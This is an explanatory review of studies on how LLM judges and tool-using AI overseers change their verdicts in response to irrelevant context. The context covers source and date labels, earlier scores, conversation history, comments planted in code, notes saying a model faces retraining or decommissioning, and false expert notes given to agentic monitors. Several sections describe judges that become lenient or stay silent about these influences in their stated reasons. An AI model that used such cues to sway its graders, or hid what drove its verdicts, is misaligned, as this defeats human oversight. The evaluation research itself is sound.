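In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four Google and Anthropic models ten times each at temperature zero on the same responses, and found that newer judges also vary. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of items in one benchmark, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5–10%, depending on the benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, the figure was about 5%. But on the items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from coin tosses.

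Most of this variation cancelled out in Gemini's overall rankings of models, so it matters more for individual verdicts than for averages. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing its flip rate. Some cloud services may also return stored answers to repeated inputs, which would make a judge look more consistent than it is.

Yagubyan counts a flip when a verdict differs from the majority, while Ayyagari counts one when two runs disagree. If a judge departs from its usual verdict in 10% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A paired test compares one run with another, so Ayyagari's measure is the right one for estimating the test's noise.

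### What a placebo rules out

A second blind run shows how much a judge varies on identical input, but adding context also changes the input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the result of the gender swap does not by itself show gender bias.

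In another experiment, two Llama models received descriptions of patients and answered questions such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The experiment tested four kinds of edit to the descriptions, such as swapping gender or adding words like "maybe". In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than resampling answers to the unedited text. In only two of those 14 did it also have a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. A developer who compared a run with context only against a second blind run could therefore easily mistake general sensitivity to wording for a specific bias.

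Paraphrasing more of the text can also change more answers. On one question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from altering 5% of a description to 60%, so a placebo should match the context in length. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which would make a real bias harder to detect.

A long placebo can considerably lower a model's accuracy. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model solved problems either on its own or after reading a long prompt full of solutions to unrelated problems. The unrelated solutions lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points, and more than half of its wrong answers matched an answer in one of those solutions. Replacing the unrelated solutions with solutions to the problem at hand made no clear difference. If the experiment had included only the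 relevant solutions, readers would naturally have attributed the whole drop to their content.

Judges do not always react this way. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), completely irrelevant information hardly changed the overall performance of most safety judges. Verdicts can flip in both directions and leave overall performance unchanged, but the result suggests developers should measure the placebo effect for their own judge rather than assume one.

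In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked judges to compare summaries under five conditions: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, swapped labels followed by the true ones, and official-looking badges that carried no information. Swapping the labels is a useful check because it reverses the prompt's meaning while keeping its length and format the same. The badges also influenced the judges, so they are not a neutral placebo.

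Counting changed verdicts can miss small effects. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses, changing the person to a woman consistently lowered the probability it gave to "professor". Yet this changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did, because the model usually favored one answer strongly. If a grader gives numerical scores or probabilities, comparing those as well as the verdicts can reveal such shifts.

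### Why repeated calls are not extra items

Calling the judge many times on each item does not make up for a small sample. Suppose the developer in the example judges each of the 200 answers ten times blind and ten times with context, and gets the same percentages. Treating the results as 2,000 separate items would raise McNemar's statistic from 2.67 to 26.7 and make an inconclusive result look almost certain. The sample would still contain only 200 answers, and if an answer has an odd feature that confuses the judge, it will probably do so in most of the ten calls.

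The correlation between calls, ρ, determines how much they are worth. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), N calls on one item carry as much information as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between calls is ρ = 0.5, ten calls provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of calls can provide more than two independent ones would. The paper found that ten real ratings provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Treating the ten as independent made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, typically 2.7 times too small.

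The same problem arises when a study reuses a few items in many conditions. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier messages affect LLM judges, produced 8,387 measurements of bias from 63 items. Because measurements of the same item were correlated, they provided only about as much information as 870 independent measurements.

The simplest way to handle repeated verdicts on the same item is to average them within each condition, take the difference between conditions, and analyse that one number per item. Another is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions.

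When a test involves several judges and kinds of context, a regression model can estimate the separate effects of each judge, context and item. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this approach for AI graders, and the accompanying paper, *Skewed Score* (2025), demonstrates it on simulated data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, recommends similar models for AI evaluations in general.

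Repeated calls are still worth making. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise that arises when a model is rerun on the same questions from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first kind. Pairing reduces the second, because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions. Wang found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, most of the remaining noise usually comes from reruns, so averaging helps considerably. On a test of 164 programming questions, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Comparing one judge with itself should benefit in the same way, as long as the developer does not count the repeats as new items.

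### Telling judges what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they learn how their verdicts will affect the model being graded. They assembled 1,520 responses to benchmark questions: 600 each from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard, and 320 from MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The responses fell into four equal groups: good answers, borderline answers with subtle faults, refusals, and openly harmful answers.

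Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. Each did so under four system prompts, the standing instructions that precede the material. The baseline prompt was just "You are a helpful AI assistant." The others added a note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT":

- The retraining note warned that models with consistently low scores would have to undergo retraining.
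- The decommissioning note warned that such models would be permanently removed from use.
- The deployment note announced that models with consistently high scores would go to millions of users.

The experiment produced 18,240 judgments. On the two safety benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on HarmBench's borderline answers shifted the most. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% with the deployment note. Gupta and colleagues had expected this note to make judges stricter. They speculate that training has made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. They also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any mention of the consequences and reported none in 4,560 judgments.

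Gupta and colleagues' main statistical argument is weaker than it looks. They divided the safety benchmark results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and note. They counted 58 cells as lenient and calculated that the probability of getting so many by chance was below one in a thousand. But the 58 include cells where nothing changed. Their full results contain 46 cells with fewer unsafe verdicts, 16 with more, and ten with no change. In six of those ten, the judge had labelled nothing unsafe at baseline, so it could not have become more lenient.

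Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where unsafe verdicts fell in 30 cells and rose in three. On WildGuard they fell in 16 and rose in 13. The average shift was −2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report averages between −2.2 and −3.5 for each judge and note across both benchmarks, but their full results give averages between −0.3 and −2.6.

The cells are also not independent. Each baseline run serves as the comparison for all three notes, so if it by chance had unusually many unsafe verdicts, all three cells would look lenient. The calculation treats the 72 cells as separate coin tosses, so it overstates the certainty.

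The study had no second baseline run and no placebo. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun with the same context. Its fall from 33.1% to 23.3% amounts to about 14 responses. Gupta and colleagues report that the five largest shifts they tested were statistically significant, but picking the largest shifts after seeing the results tends to exaggerate them.

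A placebo would also have helped explain the deployment result. The deployment note describes a reward for high scores and the other two describe a penalty for low ones, yet all three made judges more lenient on average. Perhaps the judges were reacting to something the notes share, such as the heading or the mention of an official evaluation, rather than to the stakes. A note with the same heading but routine content could test this.

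The search of the reasoning is not convincing either. It used a fixed list of keywords, such as "retrain" and "decommission", and so could miss a paraphrase. The list also included "production" and "consequence", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so finding no matches suggests that the search may not have worked properly. The full results account for only 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 judgments with a note.

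Leniency sometimes made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen wrongly labelled 10% of HarmBench's good answers unsafe at baseline and 7.3% with each of the notes. But the share of openly harmful answers it correctly labelled unsafe also fell, from 96.0% to between 92.0% and 94.7%. Reporting harmful and helpful flips separately would have shown this difference.

The study is reasonable evidence that a short note about an evaluation can make some judges a few percentage points more lenient on some material, but weak evidence that the stakes themselves caused the change or that the judges' reasoning concealed it.

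### Automated searches for unstated biases

A developer can test only the items of context that someone has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that affect a model's decisions but are mostly absent from its stated reasons. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes attributes that might influence decisions, such as an applicant's gender or writing style.
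2. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of many inputs, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the changes in each direction.
4. Another model reads the stated reasons wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of them cite the attribute, the system drops it, because the bias is not hidden.

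Testing many attributes makes false alarms more likely. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, testing 20 attributes that have no effect on the verdict would produce one false alarm on average. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A developer who tests five items of context would then conclude that an item affects the verdict only if its p-value is below 0.01.

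The system was tested on seven models that made simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The unstated gender and race biases it found favoured women and minority groups consistently, mostly by two to six percentage points. It also found biases that earlier researchers had not listed, such as two Gemma models' preference for loan applications in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same level of debt, it called the debt an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

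Having a model read the reasons is better than searching for keywords, because the model can recognise paraphrases and distinguish relying on an attribute from merely mentioning it. On 100 samples, the checking model agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the whole system on biases they had planted in a model through its instructions. The system found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly.

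Comparing two edited versions partly controls for general sensitivity to wording, as a placebo would, because that sensitivity should not consistently favour either version. But an edit may change more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason, and some flawed edits may have passed it.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to find biases in LLM judges. A language model rewrites the worse of two responses to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novelty, and the system records the bias if the judge then makes more errors. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models. But it accepts any increase in errors, however small, without a significance test, and the error rate would rise by chance about half the time even if the rewriting had no effect. The method also cannot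 measure context contamination, because it changes the responses, which would have to stay the same for that test.

A search for context contamination could combine the two approaches. A language model would read samples of a grader's input and propose items outside the work that might influence the verdict. The developer would then run the paired test on each item and correct for the number of tests. This could reveal problems nobody had listed, but it would miss any item the model didn't propose.

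## Labels, earlier scores and other context that shift LLM judges

Researchers have run versions of the paired test on several kinds of context, including labels naming an answer's supposed author and verdicts the judge gave earlier in the same conversation. The judges in these experiments only read text and had no tools for checking it.

### Labels for source, date and author

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions (from the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of short stories (from LitBench). The prompt labelled each text with a supposed source, such as a human, an expert or a language model, or a supposed date, 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

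GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, but only 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini shifted by 16 points on the same pairs. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4. Among source labels, GPT-4o favoured "expert" over "unknown source" by 18 points on ELI5, and Gemini favoured "human" over "language model" by 22 points on the stories.

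Extra text is unlikely to explain the larger shifts, because both versions of the prompt had labels. But the study reports no results without labels, so it cannot show whether the 2025 label helped an answer or the 1950 label hurt it. A shift of 4 points on 100 pairs could easily be noise.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same two datasets and six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. It added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Most of its GPT-4o results for source and date are identical to those in the first paper, so they are not independent confirmation.

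Some of the new shifts were large. On the stories, Qwen3 favoured "educated" authors over "uneducated" ones by 74 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the 2025 label by 71. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured older authors over younger ones by 29 points.

Gender labels had little effect, with shifts ranging from 6 points towards women to 4 points towards men. The paper also describes the judges as neutral on ethnicity, but this is less certain, because four of the six judges leaned towards the label "Black" by 3 to 8 points on the stories. The paper counts GPT-4o's 8-point shifts for age and education on the stories as bias.

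Nationality had a clearer effect in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models rated how far they agreed with short statements, and all four agreed less when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average fall, at 6.2% compared with no attribution, and its agreement fell by 24.4% for statements about politics and international relations. However, the experiment measured agreement rather than grades for quality, and nationality may affect ratings of political claims more than comparisons of stories.

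The judges' explanations rarely revealed the influence of a label. In *The Silent Judge*, no explanation mentioned a label. In the follow-up, at most 2% of any judge's explanations mentioned the source labels. Gemma and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations on ELI5. On the stories, these rates fell to 0% and 5%, although each judge still favoured the 2025 label by about 30 points.

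Mentioning a label is not good evidence of its influence either. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although the label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. The prompt in both studies asked for the choice first and then a brief reason, so the judges were justifying verdicts they had already given. Their explanations are little evidence of whether a judge that reasons before deciding would mention the label.

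### Earlier scores

Many AI systems send rejected work back for revision and then ask a judge to score the new version. The judge's prompt may still contain the old score unless someone removes it.

To measure its effect, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of competent but unexceptional quality. There were five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

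- The prompt said nothing about earlier attempts.
- The prompt said that the text was a revision.
- The prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, producing 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts. Kapetanovic and colleagues sensibly treated the 20 texts, rather than the individual scores, as their sample when calculating uncertainty.

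The table compares the condition with an earlier score to the blind condition.

| Judge | Average change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
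| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, which suggests the effect varies a lot from text to text. The increases in pass rate for the last two judges could be due to chance.

All the earlier scores were fails, so the experiment does not show whether a high earlier score would make judges more generous. It also cannot separate the effect of the score from other changes, because the third condition added an attempt number and changed the layout of the note. A placebo with an irrelevant number in the same position would have helped do this.

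The evidence from GPT-4.1 is mixed on whether the size of the earlier score matters. On one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 blind, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave the earlier score. Changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to a score of 4 or 5. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the note matters more than the number in it. But this description does not fit a summary about relativity, where each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

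The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a compliance system for messaging campaigns. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 rechecked those 222 blind, it corrected 48 of the errors (21.6%). Calling the task a revision made little difference, with 23.0% corrected. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected only 25 (11.3%).

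For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% when blind to 68.5% when shown the wrong label. Of its 167 correct blind verdicts, 17 changed to match the wrong label, so the harmful flip rate was at least 10.2%.

Every earlier label in these tests was wrong. In real use some would be right, and those might well raise GPT-4.1's accuracy. The results therefore show how easily a wrong label can mislead the judge, but not how much earlier labels would harm its accuracy overall.

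Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions: a direction to assess each criterion step by step before scoring, and a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. Each arrow in the table runs from the blind result to the result with the earlier score or label.

| Test | Original prompt | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the relativity summary | 4.25 → 3.82 | 4.46 → 3.83 | 4.50 → 4.04 |
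| Classifier errors corrected | 21.6% → 11.3% | 36.9% → 22.5% | 29.7% → 22.5% |
| Accuracy on the other 219 messages | 76.3% → 68.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
| Correct blind verdicts changed to the wrong label | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

The warning worked best on the 219 messages, where average accuracy did not change, although some individual verdicts did. It did not help with the summary's score. The size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the presence of the note still lowered the new score by almost half a point. A developer who tested only whether higher earlier scores led to higher new ones would wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

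The note lowered the summary's score by 0.63 points when the judge was told to reason step by step, up from 0.43 without that instruction. Nearly all of the increase came from a higher blind score, as the score with the note barely changed. For the messages, the data are too uncertain to show whether step-by-step reasoning made the judge more or less susceptible. Neither instruction can reliably replace deleting the earlier score.

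### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge can also see its own earlier verdicts when it grades many items in a single conversation. Developers often set it up this way because it costs less than starting a new conversation for each item.

The *AMEL* experiment tested this practice with three yes-or-no questions: whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Twelve models judged each of the 63 items in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, as well as several much smaller ones.

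Each model judged each item ten times per condition. Adding a history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of comparisons (29.3% for code, 10.9% for forum comments and 6.4% for meals). Chance probably explains only a small part of the change, because about 97% of verdicts in the blind run matched the judge's most common verdict on the item. There was no second blind run to test this directly.

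Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. As a control for conversation length, two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, also judged the code after 50 trivia questions. The trivia shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts by 5 points and Llama's by 18, compared with 30 and 45 points after an evenly split history of verdicts. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier judging rather than the length of the conversation.

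The direction of the shift is less clear. The paper concludes that judges shift towards the answer that dominates the conversation, and that the effect is stronger for "no", but its formula implies otherwise. For a history of mostly "no", the formula measures the change in the share of "no" verdicts, and the reported average is −11 points, which means fewer "no" verdicts. On this reading, every kind of history made "yes" more common, by 11 points after mostly "no", 10 points after an even split, and 5 points after mostly "yes".

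A separate check supports this reading. When the same two small models judged code without any history, the average probability of "yes" was 13% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 14% for Llama. The average rose after histories of mostly "no" as well as mostly "yes".

Some of these changes may have been improvements. At least a third of the code samples were clearly good, so a judge that outputs "yes" only 13% of the time is too strict. The earlier verdicts in the conversation were all correct and may have led the judge to apply a more reasonable standard. The experiment measured changes in verdicts rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the judge became more accurate.

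The paper has two other important weaknesses. About 7% of the replies could not be read as "yes" or "no", and the average effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. In a follow-up, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, and the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. The paper treats this as drift, but the items were ordered from clearly good to clearly bad, so a perfect judge would have produced a similar rise.

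*AMEL* is good evidence that earlier verdicts can change later ones, but poor evidence that a judge gets stuck repeating itself.

### Other agents' answers

In some AI systems, several agents discuss a question before one gives the final answer. A judge that reads the discussion may rate the answer differently from a judge that sees only the answer.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated this effect from the discussion's effect on the answer. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which test knowledge and reasoning. An agent answered each question, read six invented replies from other people, and answered again. The replies were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or split evenly between the two. Judges then rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5, once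 without the replies and once with them.

Wrong replies made the agent's answers worse. On TruthfulQA, the average estimated probability that an answer endorsed the wrong claim rose from 14.2% when the agent had seen no replies to 32.6% when all six replies were wrong.

Showing the same replies to the judges also changed their ratings, but not always in the same direction. Showing Mistral 7B six correct replies multiplied by about 1.9 the odds that it would rate an answer above any given level, and showing it six wrong ones divided those odds by about 1.9. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed a smaller effect in the opposite direction, rating answers higher when shown wrong replies. For GPT-5.4-mini, six wrong replies multiplied the odds by about 1.2.

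A researcher using Mistral would therefore overestimate how much bad advice harms the agent, and one using Gemma would underestimate it. Averaging the two judges' scores could hide the problem, because their errors would partly cancel.

Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no effect on TruthfulQA, but on the other two benchmarks its ratings moved in the same direction as Mistral's. The replies may still have changed its ratings on TruthfulQA, because Guerra and colleagues' statistical model only measures whether correct and wrong replies push ratings in opposite directions. If a judge lowered every rating by the same amount whenever it saw a discussion, the estimated effect would be near zero.

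The experiment also does not explain why the judges differ. A judge may rate an answer higher because it agrees with the replies or because it looks good next to them. The statistical model does not account for whether the answer agreed with the replies, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Comments and notes about code

The work being graded can also contain irrelevant context. Comments in code, for example, explain the program but do not affect what it does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed the existing comments, added new ones, and asked judges whether each program was correct.

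Comments claiming that an expert wrote the code had little effect on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, changing their accuracy by no more than 4.5 points in any of the four languages in the paper's main results. Comments saying that a beginner wrote the code had a larger effect. They lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct programs by 9 to 19 points, but hardly affected Llama 3.1 70B.

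The simple comment "correct code" had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 70B recognised 49.0% of the correct Python programs without the comment and 83.3% with it, but its accuracy on incorrect programs fell from 83.5% to 58.1%. Its overall accuracy still rose, from about 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs without the comment. GPT-4o had been less strict, and the comment lowered its overall accuracy on Python from about 74% to 72%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a small change in either case and miss how readily both judges accepted the comment's claim.

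False descriptions of the task also misled the judges. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs. This reduced some of the effects, especially those of false task descriptions, but the comment "correct code" still raised accuracy on correct programs by 8 points and lowered it on incorrect ones by 7. When the programs had no comments, the new instructions reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 66.8%.

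The context can also be a note in the judge's prompt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between two pieces of code, with notes describing each one. Some notes claimed that one piece followed an expert handbook or was a refined version of the other. These notes often improved the judges' decisions when they favoured the better piece, but seriously harmed those decisions when they favoured the worse one.

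A note can lower a judge's accuracy even if it isn't about correctness. Adding a note that one candidate had "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. This was the largest change Zhao and colleagues report for that judge.

### What predicts a large effect

The table gives the largest and smallest effects for each kind of context. The studies use different measures, so the table can't be used to rank the kinds.

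| Context | Large effect | Small or no effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Gemma 3 27B favours "human" over "language model" by 45 points on stories | GPT-4o favours it by 6 points on factual answers | Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) |
| Date label | Claude 3 Haiku favours 2025 over 1950 by 71 points on stories | Gemini 2.0 Flash favours it by 9 points on stories | Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) |
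| Gender label | None | Shifts of 6 points or less, in both directions | Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) |
| Earlier score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowers its score by 0.71 points out of 5 | No clear change for Llama 3.1 8B | Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| Earlier verdicts on other items | The usual verdict on code changes in 29% of comparisons | The usual verdict on meals changes in 6% | *AMEL* |
| Other agents' answers | Correct answers multiply Mistral 7B's odds of a higher rating by 1.9 | No clear effect for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA | Guerra and colleagues |
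| "Expert" comment in code | None | Accuracy changes by 4.5 points or less | Moon and colleagues |
| "Correct code" comment | Llama 3.1 70B accepts 34 points more of the correct Python programs | GPT-4o accepts 5 points more of the correct C++ programs | Moon and colleagues |

Ambiguity is the best-supported predictor of a large effect. In *AMEL*, the average shift was 13.5 points on items where a model's blind verdicts were most divided, and 4.1 points where they all agreed. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because evenly split "yes" and "no" verdicts can move in either direction, while unanimous verdicts can move in only one. But the pattern also matches the finding that context sways fingerprint examiners most when the prints are hard to compare. Developers can easily check for this risk by running a judge blind several times, since context is more likely to change its verdict on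 items where its blind verdicts vary.

The judge's own confidence mattered more than whether a person would call an item ambiguous. The models gave the same blind verdict every time on 79% of the items that *AMEL* labels ambiguous. A developer should therefore measure how much the judge's verdicts vary on each item rather than guess which items are difficult.

The effect of a label also depends on the type of task. Source labels generally had more effect on stories than on factual answers, perhaps because a story's quality is more a matter of taste. For five of the six judges, date labels had more effect on factual answers, plausibly because an old factual answer is more likely to be out of date than an old story.

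Code review was the task most affected in *AMEL* but the least affected in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, where an earlier score lowered ratings by only 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks. This may be because *AMEL* asked whether code was "production-ready", which is vague, while Kapetanovic and colleagues gave their judges a written rubric. *AMEL*'s five human annotators also disagreed more about code than about the other tasks when they classified samples as clearly good, clearly bad or ambiguous.

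Model size is a poor predictor of how much context shifts a judge. The earlier score affected Llama's 3B model more than its 70B model, but had no clear effect on the 8B model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest drop in score. False task descriptions in code misled GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B more than the 8B version. *AMEL* found a smaller effect for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.1 Nano, but almost no difference between Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

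The newest judges in these experiments are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and most of the others are much older. The very large label effects come from models such as Claude 3 Haiku, which few developers would now choose as a judge. Developers who use the more capable models released since then should measure their susceptibility directly, because neither a model's size nor its predecessors' results will predict it well.

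## Overseers that can check the evidence themselves

An AI overseer with tools can open the files an agent changed, query the database or run the tests. A misleading remark in the prompt should therefore matter less to it than to a judge that can only read.

### A false note about an earlier review

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four models as judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed its task. The judges received the full record of the agent's actions, tools for inspecting the results, and instructions to investigate before deciding. The tasks came from five datasets covering databases, file organisation, web research, command-line work and software repair. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

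Each judge first assessed about 980 items three times each, and its majority verdict on an item counted as its blind verdict. The researchers then added a one-sentence note to the system prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge assessed each item three more times with this note, which contained no evidence.

The table gives the harmful flip rate, the share of correct blind verdicts that the note made wrong.

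| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Command line | Software repair | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average of Opus 4.7's five rates. Some individual rates are higher, but the highest, Qwen3's 77% on databases, is 36 of only 47 verdicts.

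Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge when blind, at 76.3%. When the researchers counted only cases where the note contradicted the truth, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 74.7% to 66.8%, which was then the highest. A developer who chose the judge with the best blind accuracy would therefore have chosen the one most misled by false notes.

A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work and being unsure about it, also changed verdicts. The harmful flip rate averaged 11% across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Some of the 11% may be noise, because taking the majority of three runs reduces noise but does not eliminate it, and the study had no second blind run for comparison. The 31% is probably too large for noise to explain.

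The study also had no judges without tools. It shows that tools do not prevent context contamination, but not whether they reduce it.

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges may resist a false note better when they can verify the work, for example by running tests. Their results support this only for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, which had their lowest rates on software repair. GPT-OSS had its second-highest rate there and its lowest on web research, where there are no tests to run. Sonnet 4.6's 3% rate on software repair may also have another cause, since the repairs it judged were made by Sonnet 4.6.

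### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types:

- In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as it did when blind and reaches the same conclusion, then reverses its verdict to match the note.
- In hallucination, the judge invents evidence, or a requirement that the task never included, to justify the new verdict.
- In under-investigation, the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right and skips a decisive check.

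One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the rows, checked the fields and concluded that the work was correct, both with and without the note. But when it had the note, it then wrote that it would defer to the expert and gave the agent a failing grade.

Other cases of over-trust are less clear. In a web research task, an agent called a Chinese fiddle in a museum's collection a "huqin". The museum calls it an "erhu", which is one kind of huqin. The judge accepted the agent's answer in two of three blind runs but treated it as an error after reading the note. Because the blind runs disagreed, chance may have contributed to the change.

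Three language models classified each flip by majority vote after reading both of the judge's runs and the correct outcome. They attributed 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. (The second judge appears in the paper as both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.) The other two judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three types.

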